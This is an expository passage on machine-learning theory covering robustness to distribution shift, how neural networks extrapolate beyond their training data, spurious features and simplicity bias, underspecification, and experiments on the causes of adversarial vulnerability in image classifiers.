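If $U$ contains every mixture of day and night photographs, the worst-case risk is the risk on the worse group, which is 20% in the example above. Training on the worst group's loss then protects against any change in the proportions of day and night photographs, but not against a group missing from the training data.

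Another choice of $U$ contains every distribution within a given distance of $P$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other, if each input keeps its label. The distance $W_\infty$ instead counts the longest single move. With this second distance, the worst-case risk is exactly the robust risk from adversarial training:

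$$\sup_{W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}R_Q(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Any such $Q$ results from moving each input by at most $\varepsilon$, so no input's loss can exceed the maximum on the right. Moving every input to its own worst point gives a $Q$ that attains this maximum for every input. Adversarial perturbations of radius $\varepsilon$ are therefore the worst covariate shift in which no input moves farther than $\varepsilon$.

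The choice of distance matters a great deal. Suppose every input lies exactly 1 away from the decision boundary. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the robust risk is zero, but a shift with an average move of 0.1 can carry a tenth of the inputs across the boundary and cause an error of 10%. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the input, then

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+L\,W_1(P,Q),$$

so a small Lipschitz constant limits the damage from both kinds of change. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives worst-case bounds for the whole range of distances from $W_1$ to $W_\infty$, in which the permitted distance takes the place of the sample size. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) also assumes a bounded, Lipschitz loss and compares the guarantees of two robust training methods with those of ordinary training.

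This correspondence also explains why the two-worlds argument does not apply to a robustness guarantee. An attacker may move inputs to places where $P$ has no data, but the definition of an adversarial perturbation links the two distributions by assuming that the right answer stays the same within the radius. That assumption is plausible for changes too small to see, but there is usually no equally simple assumption for photographs from another country or camera.

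Natural shifts also tend to be large by this measure. Adding 0.2 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image to brighten it moves the image a Euclidean distance of 11, so a network that withstands every perturbation of length 1 has no guarantee against it. Low risk under one natural shift is weak evidence of robustness to attacks, because an attacker chooses $Q$ after seeing the network. Importance weighting needs a $Q$ that is fixed in advance, so it doesn't help against attacks either.

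The Rademacher bound needs no extra shift term for attacks, because robust risk is an average over $P$. The worst loss within the radius replaces the ordinary loss. However, the complexity term is no more useful than before. For the CIFAR-10 networks of Schmidt and colleagues, robust accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, so any correct bound on that gap must be at least that large.

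### Estimating the error on a real shift

The most practical bounds replace the joint error with a weaker condition. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) fix the trained classifier $f$ and search for a second classifier that agrees with $f$ on the training distribution but disagrees as much as possible on the new one. The difference between the two disagreement rates estimates how much the error of $f$ could rise. The bound holds if the true labels do not produce a larger difference than the second classifier does.

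In the four-input example, the search finds the cut between 3 and 4, whose disagreement with $f$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The bound is $0.05+0.4=0.45$, which is above the error of 0.25 when the labels stay the same. After the label of input 4 changes, the true error is 0.5, which exceeds the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg report that on a wide range of benchmarks the condition effectively always held and the bounds were consistently non-vacuous.

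The search can miss the maximum, as it can in adversarial training. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that maximising the smooth losses used in earlier work can fail to maximise the true disagreement, so the resulting bound may be too low. They propose a loss that avoids this flaw and gave more accurate estimates in their tests.

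*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a tighter bound than the classical one. It uses a measure of error that a learner can express without labels from the new distribution. This error is at most a similar error on the training distribution plus a divergence between the two distributions. The proof still compares the predictor with the best joint classifier. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a bound for recurrent networks that forecast power use. The bound stayed finite over every shift tested, while a competing bound became infinite beyond a moderate shift. Forecasting errors in these tests grew from 0.05 to 2.7 kilowatts.

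Göring and colleagues also give a certificate for ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, had an error of 37.5% on this test set, with a certified bound of 43.0%. Among these results, this bound is the closest to a large model's error on shifted data. However, the method treats the new distribution as the only one, so it cannot predict the error until someone has collected and labelled data from that distribution.

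## What networks do outside their training data

Training data cannot determine the correct output for inputs that the training distribution never produces, but a trained network still gives an output for them. That output depends on the activation function, the implicit bias of training, and which input properties happened to be correlated in the training data.

### Straight lines beyond the data

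Suppose a ReLU network fits $x^2$ on $[-3,3]$ by connecting the correct values at the integers with straight lines. Its largest error on the interval is 0.25. The last piece runs from $(2,4)$ to $(3,9)$ with slope 5, and the network continues at that slope beyond 3 because no unit switches on or off there. At $x=10$ it outputs 44 instead of 100. Using finer pieces hardly helps, because as they shrink, the last slope approaches 6 and the output at $x=10$ approaches only 51.

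More training data improves the fit inside the interval but also adds no curvature beyond the last bend. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 12 hidden units on this function. Going from 5 to 150 training points cut the error inside the interval from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly by putting the bends in better places.

With many inputs, a ReLU network also becomes linear far enough along every ray $tv$ from the origin. A first-layer unit computes $t\,(w\cdot v)+b$, which changes sign at most once as $t$ grows. A network of any depth has finitely many linear pieces, so the ray eventually stays within one of them, but this argument doesn't bound how large $t$ must be.

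Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a network's output becomes nearly linear along a ray almost immediately outside the training data. They proved that for an extremely wide two-layer network trained in the lazy regime, the slope along a ray is within $\eta$ of its final value at a distance of order $1/\eta$. Roughly, a unit whose weights are nearly at right angles to the ray can switch on or off very far out, but the share of units that switch beyond distance $t$ falls like $1/t$. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for over 99% of the variation in the outputs along rays outside the data.

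A ReLU network can therefore predict correctly far from its training data only if the correct function is nearly linear along rays. In the experiments, networks failed on quadratic functions and on sums of cosines or square roots, but usually did well on linear functions. Success on a linear function also depends on the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the network learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. The data in the earlier example, which lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, do not meet this condition.

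Tanh and sigmoid networks extrapolate differently. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that such a network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input goes to $+\infty$ or $-\infty$. It also fails on $x^2$, because it levels off while $x^2$ keeps growing.

### Drift towards a constant

The outputs of deep ReLU networks also often drift towards a constant when the inputs are images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight data sets of images and text, then tested them on unusual inputs such as noisy photographs and sketches. The networks' outputs came closer to one constant as the new inputs became easier for a small classifier to tell from the training inputs. This constant was roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input.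 For an ordinary classifier, that is the share of each class in the training data.

The cause appears to be in the hidden layers. A trained network's weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of unusual inputs lie largely outside them. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the offsets, which do not depend on the input, determine the output.

A formula by Pedro Domingos, which Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend to stochastic training, helps to explain this. Under gradient flow, training changes the output at $x$ by

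$$f_T(x)-f_0(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,\ell_i'(t)\,dt,$$

where $K_t$ is the neural tangent kernel (the inner product of parameter gradients) at time $t$ and $\ell_i'$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the output. The last layer's offset contributes exactly 1 to $K_t(x,x_i)$ for every pair of inputs. If $x$ has nothing else in common with the training examples, only this contribution remains, and training changes the output by the same amount at every such $x$.

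Drift towards a constant and linear growth are compatible because the two results concern different ways of leaving the data. Xu and colleagues study inputs ever farther along a fixed ray, whereas the theory of Kang and colleagues limits the length of the inputs and lets their direction change. For example, the network $5\max(0,u\cdot x)+0.2$, where $u$ has length 1, outputs 5.2 at the typical training input $x=u$. A random input of length 1 with 3,072 values has a component along $u$ of only about 0.018 in size, so the output is between 0.2 and about 0.3. If the component is positive, multiplying that input by 1,000 raises the output to about 90. Pixel values have a limited range, so a photograph can change direction but cannot grow a thousandfold.

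The drift towards a constant prediction is useful when that constant leads to a safe answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards on CIFAR-10: 1 for naming the right class, $-4$ for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming a class without seeing the image earns $-3.5$ on average. As the images became noisier, the predicted rewards for naming a class drifted towards $-3.5$ and the networks abstained more often.

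Adversarial perturbations were an exception to the drift. This makes sense because an attacker moves the input in directions that the network responds to strongly.

### A sine or a polynomial?

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, argue that the data from a limited range often cannot determine how a function continues. Their main example compares $\sin x$ with the polynomial

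$$x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

The polynomial and the sine differ by at most 0.007 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The sine is zero at $2\pi$ and $3\pi$, but the polynomial is about 12 at $2\pi$ and about 796 at $3\pi$.

Suppose we have $n$ measurements from this window, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\Delta$ be the root-mean-square difference between the two functions there. Whatever method we use, for at least one of the two functions our probability of identifying it correctly is at most

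$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\sqrt n\,\Delta}{2\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The reason is that all the measurements together separate the two hypotheses by $\sqrt n\,\Delta/\sigma$ standard deviations, and the best test puts its cut-off halfway. Here $\Delta$ is about 0.00145. With $\sigma=0.1$, the limit is 53% for 100 measurements, 77% for 10,000 and almost 100% for a million. Cross-validation cannot beat this limit, because it uses data from the same window.

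The argument depends on noise, and Aguilar and colleagues accept that without it the two functions are fully identifiable. Even so, after training on noise-free values of the sine, their tanh network with five hidden layers had a relative error of 0.3% inside the window and 156% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. When the same network received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs, its error outside the window was 0.3%, because every new $x$ then corresponds to a point on the circle that the training data already cover. The data contained enough information to tell the two functions apart, so the first failure was due to the network's bias.

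Suitable inputs do not always make a network accurate outside its training data. A network that learned to predict orbital periods from real planets close to their stars had an error of 79% on more distant ones. A network that received the logarithms of distance and stellar mass still had an error of 61%. Linear regression on the same logarithms, which matches the form of Kepler's third law, had an error of 3.8%.

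Pretraining can also supply an assumption, which may be right or wrong. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine with an error of 8.9%. When given values of the polynomial, it also continued them as a sine.

A few measurements from just outside the training range can be more informative than many from inside it. In 300 trials with the sine function, Aguilar and colleagues chose among four sets of inputs, one of which was the sine and cosine. Scoring the sets just outside the training range always picked the right one, while cross-validation picked it 81% of the time.

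### A guarantee for very smooth functions

Extrapolation can be provably accurate under strong enough assumptions about the correct function. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) proved this in *Into the Danger Zone* for a class of holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that they extend to complex inputs. The training inputs are drawn uniformly from a box where every variable lies between $-1$ and 1. The test inputs may come from anywhere in a larger box, where variable $i$ lies between $-\omega_i$ and $\omega_i$.

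The class has a budget $B$ for how far its functions extend into the complex numbers, and $b_i$ is the price of extending in variable $i$, so a small $b_i$ means great smoothness. The main condition is

$$\sum_i b_i\big(\zeta(\omega_i)^{2/p-1}-1\big)<B,\qquad \zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1},$$

for some $p$ between 0 and 1. The $b_i$ must also fall fast enough as $i$ grows. With $n$ training examples and a list $e$ of measurement errors, the greatest error anywhere in the larger box is then, with high probability, at most of order

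$$C\Big(\frac{n}{\log^4 n}\Big)^{1-1/p}+\frac{\|e\|}{\log^2 n}.$$

For $p=\tfrac12$ and exact measurements, the error falls roughly as $1/n$. Extending every variable's range by 10% requires the $b_i$ to sum to less than $0.36B$. Doubling every range requires a sum below $0.02B$, so the function must be much smoother.

The proof uses the ratio of two models' greatest difference on the larger box to their root-mean-square difference on the training box. For polynomials of degree 10 in one variable, the known bound on this ratio is about 840 when the range grows by 10%, and 5 million when it doubles. Adcock and colleagues choose families of polynomials for which the ratio stays moderate, so a small error on the training box implies a small error on the larger one. Their bound doesn't have the extra term that the Wasserstein bound includes for the shift.

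The guarantee suits accurate simulations better than noisy measurements. If each measurement has an error of about $\sigma$, then $\|e\|$ is about $\sigma\sqrt n$, and the second term grows with $n$, so the theorem doesn't contradict the argument about the sine and the polynomial. The theorem covers only tanh networks specially designed to imitate polynomials, and these perform no better than the polynomials themselves. But Adcock and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, and its error outside the training range kept falling as the amount of training data grew.

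### Spurious features

Image classifiers often fail on familiar features in new combinations, such as a cow on sand. A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not after a distribution shift. Suppose every training input has a true feature equal to the label, 1 or $-1$, and a spurious feature equal to three times the label. Gradient descent from zero weights with squared error finds the smallest weights that give a score of 1 at $(1,3)$:

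$$w=\frac{(1,3)}{1^2+3^2}=(0.1,\,0.3).$$

The spurious feature contributes 0.9 of that score. If its sign flips, the score becomes $0.1-0.9=-0.8$ and the answer is wrong. The weights $(1,0)$ also fit the data perfectly and would still give the right answer after the flip, but they have length 1 instead of 0.32.

The smallest-norm solution is still more robust to Euclidean perturbations than the classifier that uses only the true feature. Its boundary lies 3.16 from each training example, compared with 1 for the other classifier. The best classifier for small perturbations can therefore do badly under distribution shift.

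Adding one counterexample to the training data, a positive example at $(1,-3)$, changes the weights of the maximum-margin classifier without an offset to $(1,0)$. Real data sets usually contain counterexamples, yet networks still rely on backgrounds. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why this happens even when the true features predict every label and a linear rule is enough.

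One cause is that a small group contains few hard examples. Suppose the spurious feature has size 1, and the true feature ranges from 0.5 in hard examples to 2 in easy ones. The majority, where the two features agree, includes hard examples, but the few counterexamples are all easy. The constraints for positive examples are

$$0.5w_1+w_2\ge1,\qquad 2w_1-w_2\ge1,$$

and the smallest solution is $(0.8,\,0.6)$, with length 1. Using the true feature alone would take a weight of 2. When a hard example appears with its spurious feature reversed, the score is $0.4-0.6=-0.2$. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They found that the norm needed to fit digits or photographs does grow with the number of examples, so a small minority is cheap to fit separately.

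The other cause is slow convergence, called a statistical skew. Suppose both features have size 1 and agree in 90% of examples. Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the spurious weight soon settles near $\tfrac12\ln 9\approx1.1$, while the true weight grows like $\ln t$. The spurious weight is about 17% of the true one at $t=1{,}000$ and still 8% at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. Reversing the spurious feature would no longer flip the answer by itself, but at $t=1{,}000$ it would if the feature were also six times its usual size.

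To isolate this second effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying adds no constraints, so it cannot create a geometric skew, yet the networks relied more on the spurious feature. The researchers also trained a network to tell cats from dogs on mostly bluish pictures and some greenish ones, with colour uncorrelated with the label. Accuracy still fell by about 20 percentage points when every test picture was greenish.

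Using a spurious feature can also lower the test loss on data from the training distribution. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between lowering this loss and avoiding spurious correlations.

### Simplicity bias

Besides its size, a feature's simplicity affects whether a network uses it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, counted a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify the data using that feature alone. When several features each predicted the label perfectly, trained networks used only the simplest. In one test with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, shuffling all the complex features between examples did not affect how well the network separated the classes, but shuffling the simple one reduced that separation to chance level.

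They found the same with images that put a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard deep networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. If the digit's correlation with the label is spurious, the network fails as soon as that correlation breaks.

Simplicity bias can also make networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. A classifier that uses all $d$ features can withstand Euclidean perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, but one that uses a single feature fails at a perturbation size that does not grow with $d$. For one network trained on the combined images, Shah and colleagues computed a single perturbation that worked across images, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit. This is nearly the opposite of feature averaging, where a network is fragile because it adds up many features.

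Networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate than the complex ones. When the simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and the complex features always did, networks reached about 95% accuracy. Neither adversarial training nor averaging the outputs of several networks made them use the complex features.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for two-layer networks, though the features in their data sets are unusually separate. Because there is no general definition of a feature, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a rigorous definition of the bias for networks with one hidden layer. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the harm can arise without an obvious shortcut, even on balanced data, when one group is harder for the model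 to learn than another.

### Do larger models make it worse?

Larger networks can make fewer errors on average but many more on a minority group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, in which few of the blond people are men. They weighted the examples so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on the group it classified worst. Networks large enough to fit every training example had a worst-group error of over 60%, although their average error was lower.

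Sagawa and colleagues explain this with synthetic data in which 300 of the 3,000 training examples contradict the spurious features. The true features are so noisy that the best rule based on them gets about 16% of examples wrong. A small model cannot memorise exceptions, so it does better with the true features, because the spurious rule has an error of 50% after weighting. A large model can memorise exceptions, and it needs to memorise about 480 if it uses the true features but only 300 if it uses the spurious ones. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group too. Discarding most of the majority examples also helped large models much more than weighting did.

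Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that, in a simple setting, any method that fits all the training data with even a tiny margin violates the invariance conditions that people impose to protect against distribution shifts. In that setting, an algorithm that leaves some examples unfitted can satisfy these conditions.

However, *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) finds that adding parameters can greatly reduce the extra loss caused by a natural distribution shift. It studies a ReLU model with random hidden units, in cases where overfitting does no harm on the training distribution but the shift still causes a constant extra loss. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and Wald, who study spurious features that mislead on particular groups, because the effect of model size depends on the kind of shift and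 the balance of the data.

### Equally accurate models that differ after a shift

Models with the same accuracy on held-out data can behave very differently after a shift, a problem that Alexander D'Amour and others called underspecification in 2020. The example with features of size 1 and 3 shows why. The weights $(0.1+3c,\;0.3-c)$ give a score of 1 in training for every value of $c$, but a score of $-0.8+6c$ after the spurious feature reverses. Gradient descent never changes $c$, because all the training inputs lie in the direction $(1,3)$. If the two initial weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one run in five gives the right answer after the reversal, and the training data can't be used to tell which runs will.

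Aguilar and colleagues observed such differences in a network that detects tumours in microscope images. They trained it five times on images from three hospitals, changing only the random seed. On new images from the same hospitals, the network scored a random tumour image above a random normal one with a probability of about 0.998. At another hospital, which stained its samples differently, this probability averaged 0.754 across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.059. Converting every image to a common set of stain colours raised the average to 0.984 and cut the standard deviation to 0.001. The conversion adds the assumption, which the labels do not supply, that differences in staining are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

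Comparing several runs can reveal underspecification, but agreement between them does not rule out failure, because the runs may share a bias. Shah and colleagues found that three kinds of network learned to rely on the same simple feature. Rocha and colleagues report a similar problem far from the training data. Their ensembles of networks were confidently wrong there, even on inputs where an exact rule recovered from the same data gave the right answer.

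## Controlled experiments on the causes of adversarial vulnerability

Adversarial perturbations of photographs often contain information about the class they push an image towards. A network trained only on perturbed images with wrong labels can classify ordinary photographs far better than chance. The fragility of image classifiers must therefore come partly from patterns that help them predict new data. Other experiments show that fragility can come from fitting wrong labels, and possibly from the way a network packs many features into few dimensions. The strength of the evidence about causes depends on what the researchers changed in each experiment and what they only measured.

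### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that image data contain many non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary data but can be reversed by a small perturbation. They scale each feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, its usefulness and its usefulness under attack are

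$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

For a non-robust feature, the first number is clearly positive and the second is negative.

To test whether such features matter, they first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they then chose a target class and used 100 gradient steps to find a perturbation that made the network output that class. Each perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value if spread evenly. They relabeled each perturbed image with its target class. In one version, every class had a fixed target, so all the dog images were labeled "frog" though they still looked like dogs. In the other version, the targets were random. Finally, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unperturbed images with correct labels.

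The new network got 43.7% of test images right with fixed targets and 63.3% with random ones. Guessing would get 10%, and ordinary training gives 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine classes, the network got 64.4% right with fixed targets and 87.9% with random ones.

The fixed-target result is the stronger evidence because the visible features in that experiment are misleading. A network that learned from them, for example by labeling everything that looks like a dog as a frog, would get almost every test image wrong. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool. The new network learned the misleading rule, following it on 65.5% of test images and giving the correct answer on only 5.8%. When the perturbations came from the ordinary network, it followed the misleading rule on only 16.2%.

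A model with two features shows how this can happen. The first feature is $y$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is $0.1y$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second feature is the better predictor, but a change of 0.2 can reverse its relation to the label. The best linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40 and an accuracy of 98.7%. If we move the second feature of every example by 0.2 towards the other class and swap the labels, the first feature's relation to the label is reversed, while the second feature keeps its original relation. The best linear classifier for the new data has weights $-1$ and 40, and it classifies 91% of unmodified examples correctly.

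Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training does in Gaussian models like this one. For small radii, and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, it replaces a feature's variance $s$ with

$$\frac s2+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac s\lambda+\frac{s^2}4},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the perturbation radius. If $1/\lambda=0.1$, the two weights become 0.84 and 0.85. Accuracy on ordinary examples falls from 98.7% to 86%, but accuracy under perturbations of length 0.2 rises from 9% to 79%. In this model, robustness costs accuracy because the classifier gives up most of a useful feature.

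### Which explanations this weakens

The experiment is evidence against explanations in which perturbations exploit directions that carry no information about the label. For example, a tiny change to $x_2$ can fool the earlier classifier $0.01x_1+x_2$. If we relabel such perturbed points and train a new linear classifier on them by gradient descent, it learns mainly that a positive $x_1$ means "negative". It then misclassifies every point in the original data, where $x_2$ is always zero. A new network would likewise learn nothing about the classes from perturbations that exploit weaknesses left over from random initial weights. Feature averaging fits the experiment better, because the direction that fools an averaging network is a combination of the class centres.

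A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues removes non-robust features from the training data. They replaced each training image with one that has nearly the same last-layer features in an adversarially trained network. The search for the replacement started from an unrelated image, so that any property the robust network ignores should have no correlation with the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure using the features of an ordinary network. These are the accuracies on the original CIFAR-10 test images:

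| Training | No perturbation | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images from robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images from an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ordinary gradient training of a network with this design therefore does not produce severe fragility on every data set. This is consistent with the theorems on implicit bias, which also depend on the data. But the new images contain information from an adversarially trained network, so the experiment does not show how to avoid adversarial training.

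Non-robust features would also explain why perturbations carry over between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead proposed that networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from that data. Comparing the five designs cannot separate the two explanations, because that classifier's weights would also reflect predictive patterns in the data.

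### Objections and replies

The journal Distill invited other researchers to check the work. Two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the results on wrong labels, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). The disagreements were about what the results mean.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that robust features explain part of the random-target result. With random targets, visible features start out unrelated to the new labels, so even a faint shift towards the target class creates a correlation that a network can learn. A linear classifier restricted to provably robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target images. On the fixed-target images it reached only 6.8%, below chance, so leaked robust features do not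 explain the fixed-target result.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing useful for another to learn. Each step of the attack moves the image towards the target class for the attacked network, but towards the true class for ten other networks. At a Euclidean radius of 2.5, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 99.3% of the time and a freshly trained one 1.7% of the time. Ordinary perturbations fooled the fresh network 82.5% of the time. A new network trained on the perturbed images, relabelled with fixed targets, scored 2.8% with the special perturbations and 33.2% with ordinary ones. So a single network is vulnerable to both kinds of perturbation, and the attack method determines which kind one finds.

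Nakkiran also built a data set on which fragility comes only from overfitting. The images are all black or all white, with pixel values near $-1$ or 1, a little noise, and 10% wrong labels. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image, although it had been robust after one pass through the data. This result supports the mechanism behind the law of robustness, in which fitting label noise forces a function to be steep. Overfitting cannot explain the fixed-target experiment, because the patterns it produces would not help classify new photographs.

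In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had claimed only that many, not all, adversarial perturbations use predictive features, and that removing the "bugs" would therefore not make networks robust. They also argued that Nakkiran's perturbations support their account of transfer, since the ones that did not fool other networks were also useless for training them.

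The formal definition of a non-robust feature is a weaker part of the theory. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that a feature can meet it merely by combining a robust feature with a useless, fragile one, as the function $0.01x_1+x_2$ does. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous because every data distribution has such features. The fixed-target experiment is stronger than the definition because training on these contaminated features would not lead to correct answers on ordinary images.

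Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that a network can do well on the original test set even when trained on unperturbed images with entirely wrong labels, if the labels are another network's mistakes. The original team's explanation is that the first network might label a horse on a green background "frog", and the second would then learn the partly correct rule that green suggests frogs. Wrong labels can thus pass on any feature that the first network uses, robust or not. In the original experiment, the features can be identified as non-robust because the perturbations are small.

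The usefulness of these features also depends on the training method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features were much less useful than robust or natural ones in self-supervised learning, which trains on images without labels. Image encoders trained this way on robust features were still largely fragile under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Removing non-robust features from the data may therefore not be enough to make a model robust under other kinds of training.

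### More features than dimensions

A network may be fragile because its features overlap. A layer with $m$ units has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can still represent many more than $m$ of them by using directions that are nearly at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. Building on a suggestion by Nelson Elhage and others, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability.

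Suppose a layer represents 100 features as unit vectors in 20 dimensions, spread as evenly as possible. Two features then typically overlap by about 0.2, so one other feature at strength 1 shifts the reading of a target feature by that amount, which an offset can suppress. But an attacker can change all 99 other features at once, each by about 0.05 in the most harmful direction. This perturbation has a length of about 0.5 but shifts the reading of the target by about 1.

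Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition indirectly, by varying how often each feature appears in the data. When features were rarer, the networks represented more of them and generally became more vulnerable to a Euclidean attack, but vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In a second experiment, they applied adversarial training, which reduced the number of features per dimension.

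Both experiments are interventions, but the first changes the data as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should by themselves make the networks more robust, so the true effect of superposition would be larger than the measured one. The second experiment shows that adversarial training changes superposition, but not that this change makes the network robust.

For ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could vary only the strength of adversarial training. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. Reconstruction was more accurate for more robust networks, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. However, accuracy could also improve if adversarial training made a network discard its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to reconstruct.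 Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody knows how to change superposition directly in a real network. The claim that superposition causes fragility therefore has experimental support only in small networks.

In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 features on average, compared with 128 under a one-step attack and 351 under a multi-step attack. An attack on overlapping features should increase the number of active features, but so would an attack that adds many non-robust features.

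Superposition resembles feature averaging because many small changes add up in both cases, but width should affect the two differently. A network in superposition has fewer dimensions than features, so adding units should make it more robust if the number of features stays the same. In the theorems on feature averaging, training finds a fragile network at any width.

### How much of image space a class fills

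Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the inputs that a network places in a given class with probability above 0.9. Most of these inputs look like noise to people. The researchers sampled them by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. They then estimated the dimension of the resulting set in two ways.

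The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18=2$ rather than 3, because one direction has most of the variance.

The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In a $d$-dimensional set, the probability that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is $2^{-d}$. That is one half on a line and about one in a million in 20 dimensions, so similar distances indicate a high dimension. With too few samples the estimate comes out too low, so the values for networks are lower bounds. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, the results were:

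| Set of inputs | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Confident inputs, ordinary network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Confident inputs, most robust networks | About 250 | At least 150 |

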